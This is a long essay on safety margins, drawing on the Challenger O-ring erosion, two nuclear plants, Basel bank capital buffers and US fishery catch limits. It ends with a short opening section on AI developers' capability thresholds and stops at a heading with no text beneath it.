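| February 1984 | Erosion of first rings in two joints | Accepted erosion on future flights, with a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
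| January 1985 | Gas had passed two first rings in the joints between cases, and heat had reached a backup ring | Approved the next flight, after Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring at a nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

A ring with 0.095 inches removed had still sealed in a laboratory test, so the predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches left a margin of 0.005 inches, about 5%. Erosion on the April 1985 flight exceeded the prediction by 90%. The calculation did not cover this case because it assumed that the first ring would seal, and on that flight it did not.

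Under NASA's written definition, a launch constraint was an open problem that barred launch until engineers had solved it or had sufficient reason to think it would not recur. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the Commission that in practice it meant presenting the data at the next review and checking that the earlier reasoning still held. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and also had the authority to waive it. The managers above him apparently didn't know it existed.

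One of the safety checks was adding to the damage. Before each flight, technicians forced air into the joints to check the rings for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty. Those holes focused jets of hot gas on the rings in flight. When the test pressure was low, the joints between cases had one recorded problem in the first nine flights. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of all missions had a problem in these joints. Witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol said they had known about the connection. They kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

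Cold was another danger. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, moved the plates apart as a joint would, and timed how long the rubber lost contact with them. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit it never lost contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

The flight record was a weaker warning. All four earlier launches with joints colder than 65 degrees had erosion or escaping gas somewhere in the boosters, compared with 8 of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters were recovered. However, all four cold launches came after NASA raised the test pressure, and 7 of the 11 warmer launches after that change had the same kinds of damage. Someone with only the flight record could reasonably have doubted that temperature mattered much.

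The day before Challenger's launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned NASA about the cold and the erosion, according to Nautilus' *How Richard Feynman Found the Root of the Challenger Disaster*. Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees, while the coldest on any earlier flight had been at 53.

### A safety factor of three

Officials judging whether Challenger was safe to fly noted that the erosion in January 1985 had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed "a safety factor of three".

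The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this use of the term. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he describes a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. Under the expected load, a beam cracks a third of the way through. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, let alone a factor of three, because the design did not allow for any crack.

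A real safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed. The O-rings were not meant to erode, so erosion showed that something was happening that the engineers did not understand. They could not rule out that the next flight would erode a ring three times as deeply. The ratio also depended on the figures chosen. The test that managers had earlier used to justify flying with erosion simulated a loss of 0.095 inches, only 1.06 times the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches.

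Feynman also examined the formula behind the prediction, which Thiokol's engineers had obtained by fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the value on the curve, so erosion of twice the predicted depth would have been unsurprising even if every other assumption had been right.

Managers also relied on the shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss before Challenger. They put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the true risk were 1 in 100, there would be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, and even a risk of 1 in 9 would produce such a run about 6% of the time. Nobody could tell from the record which estimate was right. The erosion was far more informative, because it showed what was happening inside the joints on flights that had ended well.

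NASA's standards slipped for the shuttle's main engines as well as its boosters. Feynman describes what happened with the engines' turbine blades. The original rule was that two sample engines should each run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Later, engineers found blade cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then made that same time the limit for using the blades, and some later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Officials eventually argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman thought this might be true, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But by then NASA had dropped both the factor of two and its original definition of failure.

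The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this pattern "the normalisation of deviance". In her account, the people involved examined each surprising result, found technical reasons to accept it and recorded those reasons. The accepted result then became part of the standard for judging the next one. She argues that, for the most part, they were not breaking rules or knowingly gambling with lives.

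Vaughan's account fits most of the Commission's evidence, which shows that Thiokol presented data, review boards discussed it, and officials signed the waivers. Her account also explains why telling people to follow procedures would not have helped much. The Commission was harsher, and wrote that NASA had minimised the growing problem in briefings. Some evidence supports this too, such as the first erosion, which never reached the top-level review. Both accounts show the same weakness, which is that the people who had to decide whether the damage was acceptable could also redefine acceptable damage after seeing it.

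It is easy to judge people too harshly for missing a warning. Marcus and Nichols note that people in organisations receive enormous amounts of information, and that a warning which looks obvious after an accident was one among many beforehand. This is a reason to choose the stopping point before the data arrive. If the engineers had agreed in 1984 to stop flying once erosion exceeded 0.090 inches, they would not have needed to recognise the April 1985 result as special.

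### Two nuclear plants under pressure

Drift does not always end in an accident. Marcus and Nichols studied two American nuclear facilities with similar reactors, one regarded as among the best in the country and the other as among the most troubled. They interviewed 24 managers and staff in 1992 and 1994, and gave the facilities the pseudonyms Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven.

Medallion Juncture looked for problems in advance. Its staff examined every major component at least once every five years, even when the supplier said this was unnecessary, and managers' pay depended partly on whether they had dealt with persistent problems. Peninsula Haven, by contrast, reacted to problems after they occurred. It did no preventive maintenance on one piece of equipment because the supplier had not required any, and the equipment later suffered severe damage. After each incident the facility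 tended to hire consultants and replace its managers, but it rarely finished one reform before starting another.

Then both facilities had to cut costs. Medallion Juncture reduced its budget by up to 4% and began to resemble its weaker counterpart. Its engineers had more to do and were less sure they could stay alert. Newer staff were less willing to speak up, and in one incident some people present noticed a problem that those in charge did not acknowledge. The regulator demanded changes, and supervision became stricter.

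Neither facility had a catastrophe. Other plants in the industry also responded to trouble by spending more. Those on the regulator's watch list raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77% between 1985 and 1989, compared with 36% at other plants, and significant safety events became rarer across the industry between 1985 and 1988. This suggests that organisations can notice that they are close to a limit and stop moving closer. It is weaker evidence that they regain their margin, and Marcus and Nichols say it is unclear whether such changes make an organisation as safe as it was before.

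Medallion Juncture's spare staff had tracked small faults and planned for likely ones. They were a buffer against surprises, and their tracking helped show how much margin the facility had left. An organisation that cuts this kind of slack loses some of its margin and some of its ability to measure what remains.

### The argument for working near a visible boundary

If pressure always pushes organisations towards the boundary, the obvious response is to demand more margin. Rasmussen thought this would often fail. He preferred to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practise handling them. He wrote that operating close to known boundaries "may be safer than requiring excessive margins". The argument has roughly three premises:

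1. When someone adds margin, the people working within it adapt and use some of it up.
2. Margin that nobody can see wears away unpredictably.
3. People can learn to work safely near a boundary that they can see.

Operating closer to a limit can be safer if the operation is also better controlled. Suppose one vessel runs at an average of 470 degrees with a standard deviation of 12, because its operators rely on the margin and do not watch closely. Another averages 485 with a standard deviation of 4, because its operators can see the limit and correct small errors. If both temperatures are normally distributed and the vessels fail at 500 degrees, the cooler one is over the limit 0.6% of the time and the hotter one 0.009%. The hotter vessel has half the average margin but spends about one-seventieth as much time over the limit.

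### Whether people use up added margin

Researchers call the first premise risk compensation. Rasmussen cites two studies in which changes in behaviour offset an improvement in safety: a German comparison of taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, and a study of new bicycle paths in Copenhagen. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a strong version, called risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk roughly constant.

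Other evidence goes against the strong version. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. In 2019 Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets, and 18 found no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks.

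Rasmussen's own explanation may account for much of the difference. He thought people respond to how well they can control what they are doing, rather than to risk in the abstract. Anti-lock brakes change how a car handles, so a driver can feel the improvement and use it to brake later. A seat belt does nothing until a crash and doesn't help the driver arrive sooner, so the driver has little to gain by compensating.

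Compensation can also be partial. If new brakes shorten a car's stopping distance by 10 metres and the driver follows 6 metres closer, 4 metres of the improvement remain. Rasmussen points out that the driver can still be less safe than before if the new system loses control more abruptly, because there is less chance to recover from a mistake. That is a reason to examine how a system fails, but it does not show that added margin is generally wasted.

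Organisations probably compensate more than cyclists do, because they can measure a margin and make money by using it up. Many nuclear plants, for example, used better flow meters to get permission to run at higher power. Cook and Rasmussen quote a "law of stretched systems", which says that every improvement is soon used to do more work. This is too strong as a universal law, but it is a fair warning wherever people can profit by turning extra margin into extra output without asking anyone.

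### Whether hidden margins wear away

The Challenger disaster supports the second premise. Nobody knew how much of an O-ring the shuttle could safely lose, so every flight that returned seemed to show that there was still some margin left. Similarly, the operator of the Spanish grid calculated the shortfalls in its reserve only afterwards.

But some hidden margins last for decades. The unexplained 2% allowance for reactor power stayed in place from 1974 to 2000, and when the meters at Byron read low, the reactors still met their safety criteria because other assumptions in the analysis were cautious. Plant managers could not use up the margin in those assumptions as they could a maintenance budget, because changing the assumptions required the regulator's approval.

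Secrecy alone therefore does not seem to make a margin decay. Someone must also be able to use it up without permission. This matters for Rasmussen's argument because it suggests an alternative to moving closer to the limit. A regulator can show operators the boundary and still forbid them to approach it, and an automatic cut-off can enforce the same restriction on the vessel. The case for making boundaries visible is stronger than the case for smaller margins, and one can accept that boundaries should be visible without accepting that margins should shrink.

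Rasmussen could reply that rules also weaken over time, as they did when NASA granted waivers. That is true of rules an organisation can waive for itself. An outside regulator can make rules harder to waive, although regulators come under pressure too.

### Whether people can learn the boundary

The third premise has the least evidence. Rasmussen calls making boundaries visible the most promising general approach, but he doesn't report a trial in which it reduced accidents. Engineers can calculate many of the boundaries of a power station or chemical plant, which has a stable structure and well-defined hazards, but he describes finding the boundaries of less structured work as still a research problem.

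His division of accidents by size shows that the larger the possible accident, the less anyone can learn about its boundary from experience. Small workplace injuries are common enough for a company to count them and see whether its methods are improving. After a hotel fire or a train collision, investigators can study what happened and improve the next design. Nuclear meltdowns have to be so rare that engineers can't learn from a series of them and must rely on models of how one would happen.

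Cook and Rasmussen go further and say that only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary is. If so, people can learn exactly where it is only by crossing it. In some cases they can do this somewhere harmless, such as a flight simulator, a test rig or a wet practice track for drivers. What they learn there is reliable only to the extent that the practice resembles real conditions.

An error in the supposed boundary can easily reverse the comparison between the two vessels. Everyone believes both vessels fail at 500 degrees, and the temperatures are as before.

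| True failure temperature | Cooler vessel (average 470, standard deviation 12): time over the limit | Hotter vessel (average 485, standard deviation 4): time over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 degrees | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| 492 degrees | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 485 degrees | 11% | 50% |

The steadier vessel is much safer if the stated limit is right. An error of 8 degrees in that limit is enough to make it slightly more dangerous than the carelessly run vessel. The operators' skill doesn't help, because it keeps the vessel steady at the wrong point.

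The information also has to reach whoever makes the decision. Thiokol's tests with the metal plates had shown how slowly cold rubber recovered, so a few engineers could see roughly where the danger lay. But the head of the shuttle programme and the director of the launch centre told the Commission that they had not heard of Thiokol's concerns about cold.

### When the argument holds

Operating closer to a limit is easiest to defend when the system can recover after crossing it, as with the air in the cow barn, or when crossing it only spoils some product, as with the antibody drug. In both cases people encounter the limit often, learn from crossing it, and bear most of the loss themselves.

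The argument can also work for limits that a system must never cross, but the conditions are much stricter. Someone must have found the limit without running the system near it, for example by destroying identical vessels on a test site. The operators must see the same readings as the managers who set their targets. There must also be a way to stop in time that works even when the operators are wrong. A plant that meets these conditions may well be safer at 485 degrees than a poorly monitored one at 470. But it would usually be safer still at 470 with the same instruments and attention, so the reason for choosing 485 is the extra output. The owner should have to show that this output is worth the extra risk.

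The argument that closer operation can be safer fails for some systems, even if everyone is skilled and honest. If nobody knows where the limit is and the first crossing is irreversible, as with the first vessel of its kind, operators can't be shown the limit and can't try again after crossing it. Hospitals are a mixed case because staff can see how many beds are free, but nobody can say exactly how full a hospital can be before patients start to die who would otherwise have lived.

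The argument also assumes that the people who gain from working near the boundary are the ones who would suffer from crossing it. A driver who brakes late risks his own life, which gives him some reason to learn where the limit is. A vessel's owner collects the extra yield, but his workers and neighbours are the ones beside the vessel if it fails. Even a clearly visible boundary will not protect them if only the owner can see it or only he decides how close to go. Challenger's crew were in this position. John Young, the head of NASA's astronaut office, called the O-ring joint "the secret seal" because, as far as he knew, none of the astronauts had known about the problem.

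## Buffers written into regulation: bank capital and fish catches

A margin is harder to use up when the law requires it. Banking regulators and US fisheries managers both impose such margins, but for different reasons. A bank's buffer is meant to absorb losses, so regulators have to decide when the bank may draw on it and how the bank must rebuild it. A fishery's main buffer exists because fish stocks can only be estimated, and fishers are never supposed to use it.

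### What a bank must hold

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to repay. Most of it is common equity, the most dependable kind, which consists of shareholders' money and retained profits. If a bank lends £100, of which £94 came from depositors, it can lose £6 before its loans are worth less than it owes.

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. A £200,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 25% counts as £50,000. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, an international group of regulators, wrote rules known as Basel III. They require common equity to be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets at all times, and capital of all kinds to be at least 8%. A bank whose common equity falls to 4.5% has reached a regulatory limit but should still be able to repay its depositors.

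Above the minimum, the committee added a "conservation buffer" of another 2.5%, partly because banks in the crisis had cut lending but kept paying dividends as their capital fell. Lloyds TSB's dividends between 2007 and 2009 came to 167% of its losses, according to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022).

A bank whose common equity falls below 7% may carry on lending as normal, but it must retain part of its earnings, which limits what it can pay out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* requires the bank to retain a larger share as its capital approaches the minimum. National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% when they think credit is growing dangerously fast, which raises the level below which payouts are restricted.

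| Share of earnings the bank must retain | Common equity, with no countercyclical buffer | Common equity, with the full countercyclical buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% to 5.125% | 4.5% to 5.75% |
| 80% | 5.125% to 5.75% | 5.75% to 7% |
| 60% | 5.75% to 6.375% | 7% to 8.25% |
| 40% | 6.375% to 7% | 8.25% to 9.5% |
| None | Above 7% | Above 9.5% |

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £6 billion of common equity, so its ratio is 6%. If it earns £1 billion this year, it must retain £600 million and may pay out £400 million. Its ratio rises to 6.6%, so next year it must retain only 40% of its earnings. If its earnings stay the same and its lending doesn't grow, it is back at 7% after two years. It could reach 7% in one year by paying out nothing, or sooner by selling new shares.

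This example assumes that the bank has enough other capital, such as certain bonds, to meet the remaining requirements. A bank whose only capital is common equity would need a ratio of 8% to meet the minimum for total capital. At exactly 8%, it would have no conservation buffer and could pay out nothing.

Authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the countercyclical buffer, but a cut takes effect immediately. If the full buffer applied to the bank at 6%, it would have to retain 80% of its earnings. If the authorities then released the buffer in a recession, the requirement would fall to 60%.

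The rules also require supervisors to check that a bank's plans restore its buffer over a reasonable period, and allow them to set a deadline. While rebuilding, the bank may not justify generous dividends by forecasting a recovery, because shareholders, not depositors, should bear the risk that the recovery never comes. It also may not use dividends to show that it is strong, since other banks might feel they had to do the same.

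### The last taxi at the station

A buffer can fail even when every bank obeys the rules. The economist Charles Goodhart (2007), in *Liquidity Risk Management*, explains why with a story about a traveller who arrives at a railway station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because a local bylaw requires one taxi to be at the station at all times.

Goodhart told the story about liquid assets, such as cash and government bonds, which a bank can use at once to repay depositors. If a rule says that a bank must always hold a certain amount of these assets, the bank can't use that amount when depositors want their money. He added that the same is true of minimum capital.

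The conservation buffer was supposed to avoid this problem, because banks are allowed to use it. But if a bank will do almost anything to stay above 7%, then 7% is its real limit. A bank with 9% common equity can lose 4.5 percentage points before it reaches the minimum if it is willing to use the buffer, but only 2 points before it starts defending its ratio if it treats 7% as the floor. A bank that treats 7% as the floor will probably also keep some extra capital above it, as a second buffer on top of the first.

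A bank can raise its capital ratio by lending less. The bank with £6 billion of common equity could return to 7% by shrinking its risk-weighted assets from £100 billion to about £86 billion. This may be prudent for one bank, but if most banks did it in the same recession, sound businesses would be unable to borrow and the recession would get worse.

The comparison with the taxi is not exact, because loan losses reduce a bank's capital whether or not the bank wants to use its buffer. A buffer that banks refuse to use voluntarily therefore still protects depositors, but it may fail to serve its other purpose, which is to keep banks lending.

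Goodhart would rather have supervisors use their judgement than set fixed ratios, but he thinks any minimum should come with a ladder of increasingly tough sanctions. He expects a minimum without such a ladder to lead to both lax enforcement and sudden cuts in lending.

The Basel bands restrict payouts in steps like these, but some countries have removed the steps. Five of the 13 countries that answered a Basel Committee survey ban all payouts as soon as a bank enters its buffers. In those countries, a bank that falls just below the top of its buffers goes from unrestricted payouts to none, so it has a strong reason to treat the top as the limit.

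### What banks did in the pandemic

Covid-19 was the first worldwide test of the buffers. Regulators encouraged banks to use them, but hardly any did. The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) covers 232 banks, of which only two were inside their buffers at any point between the end of 2019 and mid-2020, and one of those had been there before the pandemic.

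This is weak evidence of reluctance, because most banks didn't need to use their buffers. Governments supported borrowers, supervisors discouraged dividends, and some authorities lowered the requirements. Researchers therefore looked at whether banks close to their buffers behaved differently from those with more room.

*Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2021) used data on individual loans from 298 banks to compare banks less than 3 percentage points above their buffers with banks further above them, before and after the pandemic began. It compared lending to firms of similar size in the same industry and area, to separate banks' willingness to lend from firms' demand for loans. The banks close to their buffers lent 2.7 percentage points less.

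Their customers could not fully replace the missing loans. Firms that had got more than three-quarters of their borrowing from such banks borrowed 5.3% less than firms that relied mostly on banks with more room. Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2022) found in *Caution* that the lending shortfall also reduced employment, although state loan guarantees softened the effect.

Banks close to their buffers were also less profitable and had worse loans, so they might have cut lending anyway. To check their results, the researchers matched these banks with others that had been similar before the pandemic.

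Studies elsewhere are less consistent. Berróspide and colleagues, as summarised by the Basel Committee, studied 16 US banking groups and about 54,000 firms. Groups with less room than the median cut lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to the others, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to end a lending relationship. Duncan and colleagues found no significant effect across a broader set of US banks. The committee's own analysis of up to 152 banks in 20 countries found that banks with more room lent more, but the result was no longer significant once the committee controlled for differences between the banks. The committee suspects its half-yearly data were too coarse.

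Banks' choice of capital targets tests Goodhart's point more directly. If banks regarded buffers as usable, raising the minimum should move their targets more than raising a buffer by the same amount. A study of 70 euro-area banks found no such difference. American banks had behaved similarly under an older system, in which supervisors impose tougher measures as a bank's capital falls below successive thresholds. In late 2005, before the financial crisis, many had total capital ratios just over the 10% needed to be classified as "well capitalised".

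Banks are probably reluctant to use their buffers, though the effect on lending seems moderate. The reason for their reluctance is harder to establish. About a third of the supervisors surveyed for the Basel Committee during the pandemic pointed to market stigma, since no bank wants to be the first to look weak. A fifth thought banks were saving capital for losses that might still come. This second motive is not a fault in the rules, because the buffer is partly meant to absorb later losses.

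A regulator can promise a bank plenty of time to rebuild its buffers, but it can't promise that investors and rating agencies will wait as long. Some bank bonds pay interest that the bank must cancel if its capital falls too far, and the bank never makes up the missed payments. The rating agency Fitch typically expects a bank to rebuild its buffers within two years, and Moody's within two to three.

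### A reserve that works without being used

The best reply to the taxi story is that a reserve can prevent an emergency without being used. Diamond and Kashyap (2016) make this argument in *Liquidity Requirements, Liquidity Choice and Financial Stability*, using a model of bank runs. Depositors in the model can't tell whether their bank could survive a run, and some receive a worrying signal about the bank. If they expect others to withdraw and the bank to run out of cash, they have good reason to withdraw first.

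Suppose a bank has £100 million of deposits and knows that customers will withdraw £20 million for ordinary reasons. Without a rule, it might hold just £20 million in cash, because cash earns less than loans. If a rule requires it to have cash equal to 10% of its remaining deposits even after those withdrawals, it must start with £28 million. If nervous depositors would withdraw at most another £8 million, the bank can pay them all. Depositors who know about the rule have less reason to run, so the £8 million may sit unused for years and still help prevent runs.

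This answers part of Goodhart's objection, but depositors will be reassured only if they believe the bank could use the cash in a run.

Diamond and Kashyap's argument is also about liquidity. Capital can reassure people too, and in the pandemic the cost of insuring against a bank's default rose less for banks with more common equity. But bad loans lose money even when depositors are calm. Since unused capital can't prevent a recession, even if it can deter a panic, regulators still need banks to be willing to use their capital.

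### Lowering the limit in a crisis

Regulators can temporarily remove a buffer instead of persuading banks to let their capital fall into it. This lowers the capital level at which payout restrictions begin, so a bank can lose capital and still be above that level.

The pandemic gave some evidence that this works. Euro-area authorities released more than €140 billion of common equity, though only €20 billion came from buffers designed to protect the whole financial system. The rest came mainly from relaxing requirements for individual banks. Couaillier and colleagues estimate that lending rose by 3.1% at the banks that benefited, relative to similar banks, and that the effect was stronger at banks closest to their buffers. The Basel Committee found weaker evidence that releasing the countercyclical buffer worked, perhaps because few countries had one to release.

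Britain is now moving further in this direction. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), published in July, proposes eventually replacing the current buffers with one that regulators can release in a crisis and banks can use without automatic limits on payouts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Statement on enhancing the usability and releasability of capital buffers* (2026) endorses that goal. As a first step, the authority would release the extra buffer it requires of banks whose failure would damage the British economy. In November it consulted on cutting that buffer to zero in a shock and rebuilding it over several years, with 12 months' notice before each stage, according to Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026).

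Rebuilding the buffer slowly matters as much as releasing it, because a bank that expects to need the capital back within a year will be reluctant to lend it out. The Bank of England's stress tests used to discourage such lending, because banks had to stay above a level that included the same buffer. In future that level will fall when the authority releases the buffer.

Releasing a buffer helps only when the whole banking system is in trouble. If a single bank makes bad loans, regulators will not lower everyone's requirements, and that bank still faces the automatic restrictions. Removing those restrictions would help it keep lending, but it would also remove the rule that stops a weak bank from paying large dividends. In 2020 supervisors used their own powers to hold dividends down at capital levels well above those where the automatic limits begin, but in 2007–09 banks kept paying dividends.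 Without automatic limits, depositors would have to rely on supervisors acting early, when banks still look healthy.

Britain is also reducing the total capital it expects banks to hold. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital, which is common equity plus certain loss-absorbing bonds, from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. It has since proposed lower requirements for the largest domestic lenders, and estimates that its wider reforms could free £175 billion of lending capacity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

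This is a separate decision from making buffers usable, and the case for it is weaker. The Bank of England found no evidence in July that banks were restricting lending to protect their capital, so they may pay much of the freed capital to shareholders. Some of those it consulted noted that 13% is near the low end of academic estimates of the best level. Supporters replied that banks had come through recent shocks well, but governments absorbed much of the damage in the largest of those shocks.

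### From the overfishing limit to the catch target

Fisheries managers have a harder measurement problem than banks. They estimate the size of a fish population from surveys, catches and the ages of the fish, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

In 2006 Congress required annual catch limits for almost every federally managed fish stock. Eight regional councils, whose members include fishers and state officials, propose the limits, and the National Marine Fisheries Service approves and enforces them. The service's guidelines set out a series of four figures. For example, scientists might estimate that a stock can support a catch of 1,000 tonnes this year.

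| Figure | Who sets it | What the gap below the previous figure covers | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | Scientists, from the estimated size of the stock and the highest sustainable rate of fishing | | 1,000 |
| Acceptable biological catch | The council's scientific committee, using a level of risk the council has chosen | Scientific uncertainty | 881 |
| Annual catch limit | The council, which may not go above its scientists' figure | Any further caution, for example for economic or ecological reasons | 881 |
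| Annual catch target | The council, if it chooses to have one | Imperfect control of the catch | 801 |

The first gap works much like a guard band, except that most of the doubt is about the limit itself. Many councils calculate it from an accepted probability of overfishing:

catch = limit × exp(zσ)

Here σ measures the uncertainty in the estimated limit on a logarithmic scale, and z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with the accepted probability. The formula assumes the true limit is lognormally distributed around the estimate. A catch C then exceeds the true limit with probability Φ(ln(C/limit)/σ), and setting this equal to the accepted probability gives the formula.

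If the council accepts a 40% chance of overfishing, z is about −0.253. With σ = 0.5, the catch is 1,000 × exp(−0.127), or 881 tonnes, about 12% below the limit. The table shows the gap for other choices.

| Accepted chance of overfishing | Gap below the limit, σ = 0.5 | Gap below the limit, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 6% | 12% |
| 40% | 12% | 22% |
| 30% | 23% | 41% |
| 2.3% | 63% | 86% |

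The guidelines allow at most a 50% chance of overfishing and recommend a lower one. That limit follows *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000). The fisheries service had set a quota for summer flounder that had only an 18% chance of meeting its conservation target, and the appeals court ruled that the chance had to be at least 50%.

Even a 40% chance of exceeding the limit would be reckless for a heated vessel, but a fish stock can usually recover from a year of slight overfishing, and managers can lower the next limit. Reducing the chance to 2.3%, as the vessel's guard band did, would mean cutting the catch by 63%, which would ruin many fishers.

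The formula controls how often the catch is too high, but not by how much. With σ = 0.5, there is a 10% chance that the true limit is 527 tonnes or less, in which case a catch of 881 tonnes would be at least 67% too high. If the error comes from the way scientists model the stock, it may persist for years.

The Pacific council's scientists originally set σ at 0.36 for the best-studied stocks, based on how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed. This method can't detect an error that all the assessments share. They later raised σ to 0.5. They use larger values for stocks they know less about, and increase σ as an assessment gets older. This gives fishers a reason to want better science, since halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the permitted catch in the example from 881 to 939 tonnes.

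Goodhart's taxi objection applies to a bank that never uses its buffer, because the capital stands idle. It doesn't apply to the gap below the estimated overfishing limit, because the true limit may already lie inside that gap. Allowing fishers to catch the "spare" 119 tonnes in a bad year would make overfishing more likely without reducing uncertainty about the number of fish.

### A separate gap for enforcement

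Managers also can't control exactly how much people catch. In the example, the council knows that catches have overrun the target by up to 10%, so it sets the target at 881/1.1, or 801 tonnes. If boats land 20 tonnes a day and closing the fishery takes five days, managers must order the closure when the catch is still 100 tonnes below the limit.

Keeping this gap separate from the scientific one makes it clear who can reduce each. Better fish surveys would narrow the scientific gap, while faster reporting of landings would narrow this one.

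In the Gulf of Mexico red snapper fishery, each commercial boat has had its own share of the quota since 2007 and must report what it lands, and the commercial fleet has stayed within its total. Managers estimate the recreational catch largely from surveys, often after the season has ended, and anglers repeatedly exceeded their quota. Commercial fishers sued, and in 2014 a federal judge ruled that the government had not done enough to hold anglers to their limit. Managers then set the anglers' target 20% below that limit. Both groups fished the same stock, with the same scientific uncertainty, but only the anglers needed the extra buffer because managers could not count their catch in time.

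### Whether the fish recovered

American fish stocks are in better condition than they were before the catch limits. In 2007, about 17% of stocks with known status were subject to overfishing, meaning people were catching them too fast. By the end of 2023, 6% were. The share that were overfished, meaning the population was already too small, fell from about 24% to 18%. The fisheries service counted 50 stocks as rebuilt since 2000.

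It is hard to say how much of this the buffers achieved. There is no comparison group, and managers also restricted fishing gear, bought out boats and gave fishers individual quotas. Many fleets catch less than their limit anyway.

The 6% also partly reflects the fact that managers judge overfishing against their latest estimates. If a council accepts a 40% chance of overfishing and the fleet catches 881 tonnes, the official list will normally show no overfishing, because 881 is below 1,000. An error in the estimate appears only when a later assessment revises it.

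This happened with cod in the Gulf of Maine. A 2008 assessment indicated that the stock was recovering well. The next, in 2011, found far fewer fish, and managers cut the catch limit for 2013 by 77%. By 2014 scientists put the spawning population at 3% to 4% of its target. A 12% gap offers little protection when an assessment may have overstated the stock several times over.

### Who sets, checks and enforces each buffer

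| | Bank capital | US fisheries |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the size of the buffer | International regulators, with additions by national ones | The regional council chooses the accepted risk, and its scientists estimate the uncertainty |
| Who takes the reading | The bank, under supervision | Government scientists estimate the stock, and managers count the catch |
| What happens inside the buffer | The bank must retain more of its earnings | Managers may close the season before the catch reaches its limit |
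| What happens past the limit | Supervisors step in; in the US, a bank that is short of capital must submit a plan to restore it and can't pay dividends | Managers must correct the overrun, and for an overfished stock usually deduct it from the next year's limit |
| How the reserve recovers | Retained earnings or new shares, over a period that supervisors accept | A rebuilding plan, normally of no more than ten years if the biology allows |

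Some fisheries also have a rule similar to the banks' bands. For many Pacific groundfish, the permitted catch starts to shrink when the spawning population falls below 40% of its unfished size, and reaches zero at 10%. Under both systems, banks and fisheries must hold back more as the reserve shrinks, and they know the requirements in advance.

Regulators set a bank's capital buffer, but the bank calculates its own capital ratio, and large banks often use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. A bank that underestimates those risks will appear better capitalized than it is. Regulators therefore also apply a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures and ignores risk weights. The ratios can also be out of date, because under the rules in the eCFR, the buffer that determines how much many US banking groups can pay out this quarter is based on ratios from the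 last day of the previous quarter.

In fisheries, people who profit from the catch sit on the councils and help choose the accepted risk, but they don't estimate the size of the stock. The law limits their influence by forbidding a council to set a catch limit above its scientists' figure. If a catch exceeds its limit more than once in four years, the guidelines also call for managers to review the whole system of limits for that stock.

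Even so, a government can disregard its own buffer. In June 2017 the Commerce Department, which oversees the fisheries service, extended the season for private anglers catching red snapper in federal waters of the Gulf from 3 days to 42. The department acknowledged in its notice that the anglers would substantially exceed their limit and that this might delay the stock's recovery by up to six years. Regulators release a bank's buffer under a plan for a crisis and expect the bank to rebuild it. The department faced no such crisis in the stock, and the anglers had wanted a longer season.

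## How AI developers keep a distance from capability thresholds

AI developers write, measure and enforce most of their own safety margins. The limit is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

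A capability threshold is a limit set by a rule, and a model can pass it without causing harm if the safeguards are ready. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A developer can stay safe by holding the model below the threshold or by strengthening the safeguards before the model reaches it. Most developers want to do the second, and a margin below the threshold gives them time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include timetables for testing and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

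### How a model can pass a threshold unnoticed

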